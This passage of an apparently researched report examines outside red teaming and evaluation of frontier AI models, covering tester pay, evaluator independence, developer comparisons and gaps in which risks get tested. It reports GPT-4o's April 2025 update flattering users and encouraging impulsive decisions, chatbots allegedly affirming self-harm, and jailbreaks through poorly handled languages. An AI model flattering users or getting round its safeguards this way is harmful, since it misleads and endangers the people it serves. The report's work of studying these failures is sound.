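| Government funding | UK AISI | Keeps company money out | Politics can affect the work, and salaries may be too low to attract experts |

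The case for paying testers is strong. A thorough test takes days or weeks, and a company that doesn't pay will mostly recruit people with secure jobs or a reason to want early access. A human rights lawyer in Nairobi may be able to volunteer an evening, but not 40 hours. Longpre and colleagues criticise companies' access programmes for both poor funding and limited representation, and the two problems are probably connected. Payment is also fair, since the company benefits from the work.

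Paying outside testers by the hour would not cost a large company much. At $100 an hour, the 5,000 hours of outside testing for GPT-5 would come to about $500,000, though OpenAI has not said what it paid.

The case against company money is stronger for organisations than for individuals. A chemist who earns $2,000 from a week of red teaming can easily manage without another invitation, but an organisation with 20 employees and three clients may not survive losing a client.

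Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. To keep every client below 10%, an auditor needs at least 11 clients, and there are not many more frontier AI developers than that. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

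OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors because it wants the field to be well funded and sustainable. This is a better policy than relying on volunteers, but it lets OpenAI decide how much of the field's income to provide.

### The Sora protest

The most public dispute over unpaid testing concerned Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI gave about 300 artists early access, and on 26 November 2024 some of them posted a working connection to Sora on Hugging Face for anyone to use, with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, explains that the group had shared access to the model, not the model itself, so OpenAI could shut the connection down. It did so after three hours. By then users had made 217 videos, according to Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, an account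 by one of the organisers.

The artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was really using them for publicity. They said that hundreds of people were testing the product and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that the few who won a competition to have their films screened would get minimal compensation. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They did not oppose AI as an artistic tool, and recommended several open-source video generators.

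OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use Sora. It said it was glad to offer them free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said artists only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

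The artists complained that their work was valuable and unpaid, but OpenAI's reply addressed an accusation of forced labour, which they had not made. OpenAI partly confirmed their actual complaint by saying that artists had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards. A year later, it published a definition of compensation for third-party assessors that can include free use of a model. That may be reasonable for a researcher who needs the model for an experiment, but less so for an artist who cannot show the results without permission.

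OpenAI's published replies also did not address its approval of videos. Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* reports that the artists declined to say whether OpenAI could legally stop them from sharing their work. If the artists' description was accurate, the public had seen only videos that OpenAI had approved. But the letter did not describe a safety flaw that OpenAI had suppressed, so the protest is better evidence that OpenAI controlled publicity than that it hid a danger.

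The programme seems to have combined testing with marketing, which was a mistake. A company can reasonably ask artists to promote a product or to look for its faults, but artists who do both will have trouble convincing anyone that they are independent. The protesters could speak freely only because they were willing to lose their access to Sora and any future projects with OpenAI.

### What testers risk and gain

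Red teamers have to think like attackers and read or look at what the model produces, which may include violence, abuse or hatred. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work can harm them psychologically and make them less productive, especially if they belong to marginalised groups. The people best able to recognise a subtle prejudice are often its targets, as Boru Gollo was when he tested GPT-4.

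Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for testers. They do not report how many of OpenAI's testers have suffered harm or used mental health support, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is or whether these measures work.

Testers can also gain much more from early access to a model than from their fee, a problem Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". A scientist who sees a model months early can plan experiments before rivals know what it can do, and a business can start designing a product around it. Labenz's company was an OpenAI customer when he joined the GPT-4 red team. Unpaid testers can have such interests too, so they are not necessarily impartial.

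A tester may also stand to gain a job with the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's own disclosures that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. METR deserves credit for revealing this, but it would have been better to take the evaluator off the assessment, because they had a personal reason to please Anthropic, whether or not it affected the work.

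Bak-Coleman mainly criticizes AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations. It asks whether evaluators are working for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have just left or are about to join. Someone could leave OpenAI on Friday and start evaluating its models on Monday without having to mention the old job in answer to that question. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

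Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, about a year and a half before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Such a tie could make an assessor too harsh on OpenAI instead of too lenient, and OpenAI might reasonably object to it.

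### Ties to effective altruism

In 2026 critics began to question whether the leading evaluators were independent. Many of these organisations have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. For example, a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

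Gyges makes the most detailed case against METR. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. He also points out that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, funded the programme. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along, but admits that he cannot prove it.

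Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind AEF-1. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups with similar funding. METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which he also cites, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

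METR told Axios that it doesn't take funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

The last point is convincing but limited. Someone who has trained a large model knows where a company might hide a problem, and few people have that experience. That is a good reason to employ such people, but it doesn't justify letting them assess their friends. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which recent employees of AI companies would do specific technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

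None of these critics identifies a finding that an evaluator changed because of a donor, a spouse or a former employer. It is also unclear how such ties would bias an evaluator. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make the same person alarmist. METR's assessments of individual models have mostly been reassuring, but it also criticised Anthropic's public account of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, a record that is hard to explain as simple loyalty to Anthropic.

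The critics are still right that trust requires more than honest staff. METR could satisfy many of them by keeping people off assessments of companies they have close personal ties to. Gyges proposes that an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest, which would cost little compared with the benefit.

### What accountants and aircraft inspectors learned

Financial auditors also depend on the companies they examine, and have for much longer. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal, as a warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have lost Andersen the larger consulting contract. Andersen could also have ended up auditing work it had helped design.

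The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted such combinations and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. But companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found superficial work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI. It would help because readers currently have few ways to find out whether an evaluator did a careful job, and better contracts cannot solve that problem.

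The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people, is a closer parallel to embedded evaluation. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees certify 96% of the aircraft's parts on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. METR's embedded evaluators are better protected because Anthropic does not pay their salaries. But they too work every day among people who want to release a product, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

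Testing can work even when the company being tested pays for it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and its safety mark appears on 22 billion of them a year. This works partly because shops and customers avoid products without a trusted mark, so the laboratory's reputation is worth more to it than any single client. AI buyers have no equally familiar mark to look for.

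Brundage and colleagues list several ways to separate the auditor's income from the company's approval. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could manage a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence about how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat trial makes a common fund with random assignment of auditors the best candidate for an early experiment.

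The greatest difference between AI testing and financial auditing is legal. Auditors of public companies work under mandatory rules and standard terms, and when a company withholds information, they can say so in a formal opinion that investors understand. An AI company can usually choose a different evaluator or, in many places, use none. Paying auditors from a common fund would not change that unless the law also required companies to give those auditors access.

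Even a fully independent auditor would need clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did not consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude to be audits, and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the current talk of auditing is still premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators assessing a model's safety have no equivalent of the bank statements that accountants use to check a company's books.

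## Which launches, risks and people were left out

Most arguments about testers' independence concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which often invite outsiders to test their models and publish a good deal about the testing. Some other developers have released powerful models without naming any outside testers. Even the best-tested models have been tested far more for some dangers than for others.

### Nine developers compared

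The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and a survey. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, four of the nine had named outsiders who tested their flagship model before release.

| Model | Outside testers named | Fullest access reported | Developer's grade for risk assessment |
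|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Helpful-only version | C+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints with chain of thought | C+ |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Version with safety filters off | C+ |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and five others | Helpful-only version | D+ |
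| xAI's Grok 4.1 | None | None reported | D- |
| DeepSeek's V4 | None | None reported | F |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None reported | F |
| Mistral's Large 3 | None | None reported | F |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | None | Z.ai says it commissioned no outside tests | F |

Only Z.ai said explicitly that it had used no outside testers. The other four may have used some without announcing it, but customers cannot rely on tests they don't know about. xAI is American and Mistral is French, so the divide is not simply between American and Chinese companies.

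The list of testers is more useful than the grades. The institute chose seven experts to assign the grades, and they could weigh the evidence as they liked and also considered internal testing. This helps explain why Anthropic, which named one outside tester, got a better grade than Meta, which named eight. One reviewer still criticized Anthropic's "minimal external footprint".

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. It may have improved after the cutoff for evidence. It had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Grok 4.5 among July's new releases.

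METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, which is possible when anyone can download a model. But it could test them only after launch, and without the kind of answers about training that OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.

None of the nine companies reported commissioning an independent review of its own safety evaluations. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass without inviting anyone to test its models.

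### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for all major releases that advanced the state of the art. A Google spokesperson said the model had undergone testing before release.

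According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, Google then published a model card on 16 April that did not mention external testing, and on 28 April added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them. Its further technical reports that spring did not name them either.

In August, after 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was fulfilling them. The spokesperson said that UK AISI and other outsiders checked its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release. Google also named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside experts who had received the model.

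If Google's account is right, some outsiders probably did test Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, and the clearest failure was in disclosure. That failure was still serious, because for about a month users could not tell from Google's published documents that anyone outside the company had examined the model.

Google has since become more open. It told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside group had continuous access to Gemini 3.1 Pro for more than two weeks, and the index lists the testers by name. Their tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But Google writes and has final say over the public summary of their findings, so readers still depend on Google to report anything embarrassing.

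### Which risks get tested

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises involved GPT-4, Bing Chat, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Gopher, and the models that hackers attacked at DEF CON.

In every exercise, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Organisers published specific examples from only three exercises, and only one exercise produced a full public dataset, of 38,961 attacks. No organiser published the complete cost of an exercise. No exercise led a developer to withhold a model, though the models tested at DEF CON were already public.

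No team can test everything, and if a report doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell whether the testers found nothing or never looked. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend that reports identify the significant risks that testers knew about but didn't test. This would take a developer almost no effort and would reveal little to an attacker.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by type of risk. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently or disagree about, such as hate speech or bomb-making instructions that are already easy to find. Nineteen dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think the field neglects the second type. They may be right, but "jailbreak" was one of their main search terms, which would tend to turn up papers about getting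 models to produce forbidden content.

A newer study looks at harms that spread through society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- worse performance for some groups of people
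- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers scored the detail reported for each evaluation from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' work 2.64. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside papers by topic, so each paper was likely to say something about that topic, whereas a developer got a zero for every topic its report omitted. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, not how good it was.

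Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies left out environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Only two people gave these explanations, but they fit the decline, since a company that once published such figures could presumably still produce them.

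The ranking of developers depends on which risks are counted. DeepSeek, which failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, averaged 0.77 across the seven topics, slightly above OpenAI's 0.74 and well above Anthropic's 0.51. DeepSeek scored higher mainly because of what it published about costs and privacy, while OpenAI and Anthropic both reported more than it did about bias. Google had the highest average of the four, at 1.30.

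Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo and UK AISI because these groups mostly study dangers outside the seven topics. The omission reflects a division of labour in which developers invite specialists in biology, hacking and scheming to test models before launch, while academics who study bias or privacy usually have to wait until the model is public.

Coverage is uneven even within biology. None of the nine developers reported a controlled trial of how much its flagship model in the index would help an attacker, although Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6.

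### Which people take part

OpenAI has recruited more widely since it tested GPT-4 with a mostly Western panel, and GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages. But it has published little about what it learned from adding languages and regions.

A larger panel helps most when any tester might notice the problem. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, a panel of 100 would find it about 63% of the time, and a panel of 400 about 98%. But if only a Swahili speaker could recognise the flaw, 400 testers who don't speak Swahili would be no more likely to find it than 100.

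Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still limited to English, and that most employees who do red teaming know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Outside experts can supply this knowledge, but only if the company realises it needs them.

Neglecting a language also affects people who don't speak it. Feffer and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got around a model's safeguards by writing in languages it handled poorly. Attackers could try the same with translation software, so a developer that tests a model's refusals only in English may overestimate how well they protect anyone.

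The amount of time testers have matters as well as the number of testers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, and left harder ones untested. None of the six exercises gave a large crowd both plenty of time and freedom to explore. An exercise that did would be the fairest test of whether more people find more kinds of problem.

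The people most exposed to harm are the hardest to include in testing. Feffer and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to involve marginalised people directly. Some groups will always need someone to represent them, since a company should not ask a suicidal person to find out whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice. A psychiatrist or crisis counsellor could test the chatbot on their behalf, but the index lists no outside testing aimed specifically at users in distress.

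Some users are also left out because of the model they use. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers mostly evaluate popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a model built for a smaller market may get little outside evaluation before or after launch.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

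OpenAI explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

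The expert testers who tried the update before launch were OpenAI employees. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

The automated tests looked good, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

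OpenAI does not mention any outside testers for the update. It uses external red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, whereas this was one of a series of updates to an existing model. Outsiders had tested GPT-4o a year earlier, but OpenAI had since retrained it several times. An update can change a model's character a lot, so a company that invites outsiders only for big launches will miss some important changes.

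Outside testers might not have prevented the mistake, since OpenAI launched the model even though its own experts had sensed that something was off. A psychologist might have described the danger more precisely, which would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling. But the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, and in this case the user was the person at risk.

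The trial with ordinary users also shows the risk of simply enlarging the panel. It may well have involved more people than any red team, but it produced the wrong result because people enjoy being flattered. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised several changes to its process:

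- Staff would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.
- The launch process would include tests for sycophancy.
- Some volunteers would be able to try new versions early and give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the main fault, which was that the testers' concerns carried too little weight. But none of the promises requires an outside specialist, and volunteers who sign up for early versions are likely to be enthusiasts.

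The risk also extended beyond one bad update. By 2026, families had sued OpenAI and Google over deaths, alleging that chatbots had encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry's usual list of dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The alleged harms involve ordinary conversations, which specialists in weapons and hacking are not brought in to examine.

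### What other methods do better

No panel could try everything that 500 million people might ask. Majumdar and colleagues want much broader red teaming, but they accept that testing before launch can never anticipate every problem, because attackers and users keep changing what they do. They recommend continuous monitoring after launch. The April update supports this recommendation, since within two days of the rollout OpenAI recognised a problem it had missed beforehand.

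Automated attacks are easier to repeat than attacks by people. In 42 of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, researchers used AI to help write attacks or judge the results. In another 14, a program kept altering a prompt until it found one that worked. A developer can run such attacks on every update, including those too minor to justify recruiting a panel. But the programs that judge the results are often trained on existing collections of offensive text, so they recognise only certain kinds of offence, and someone still has to discover a new kind before they can detect it.

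Bug bounties can attract attackers the company would not have thought to invite. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions. Bounties are an efficient way to test a safeguard because the company pays only for success. They work less well for prejudice or flattery, where it would be hard to define a winning entry. xAI's bounty excludes the model's behaviour, and the index found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

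Monitoring catches a problem only after somebody has encountered it. It also requires the developer to keep control of the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download many of their models, and they cannot monitor or recall the copies. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that such open models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Testing before release matters most for these models, but their developers have reported the least testing.
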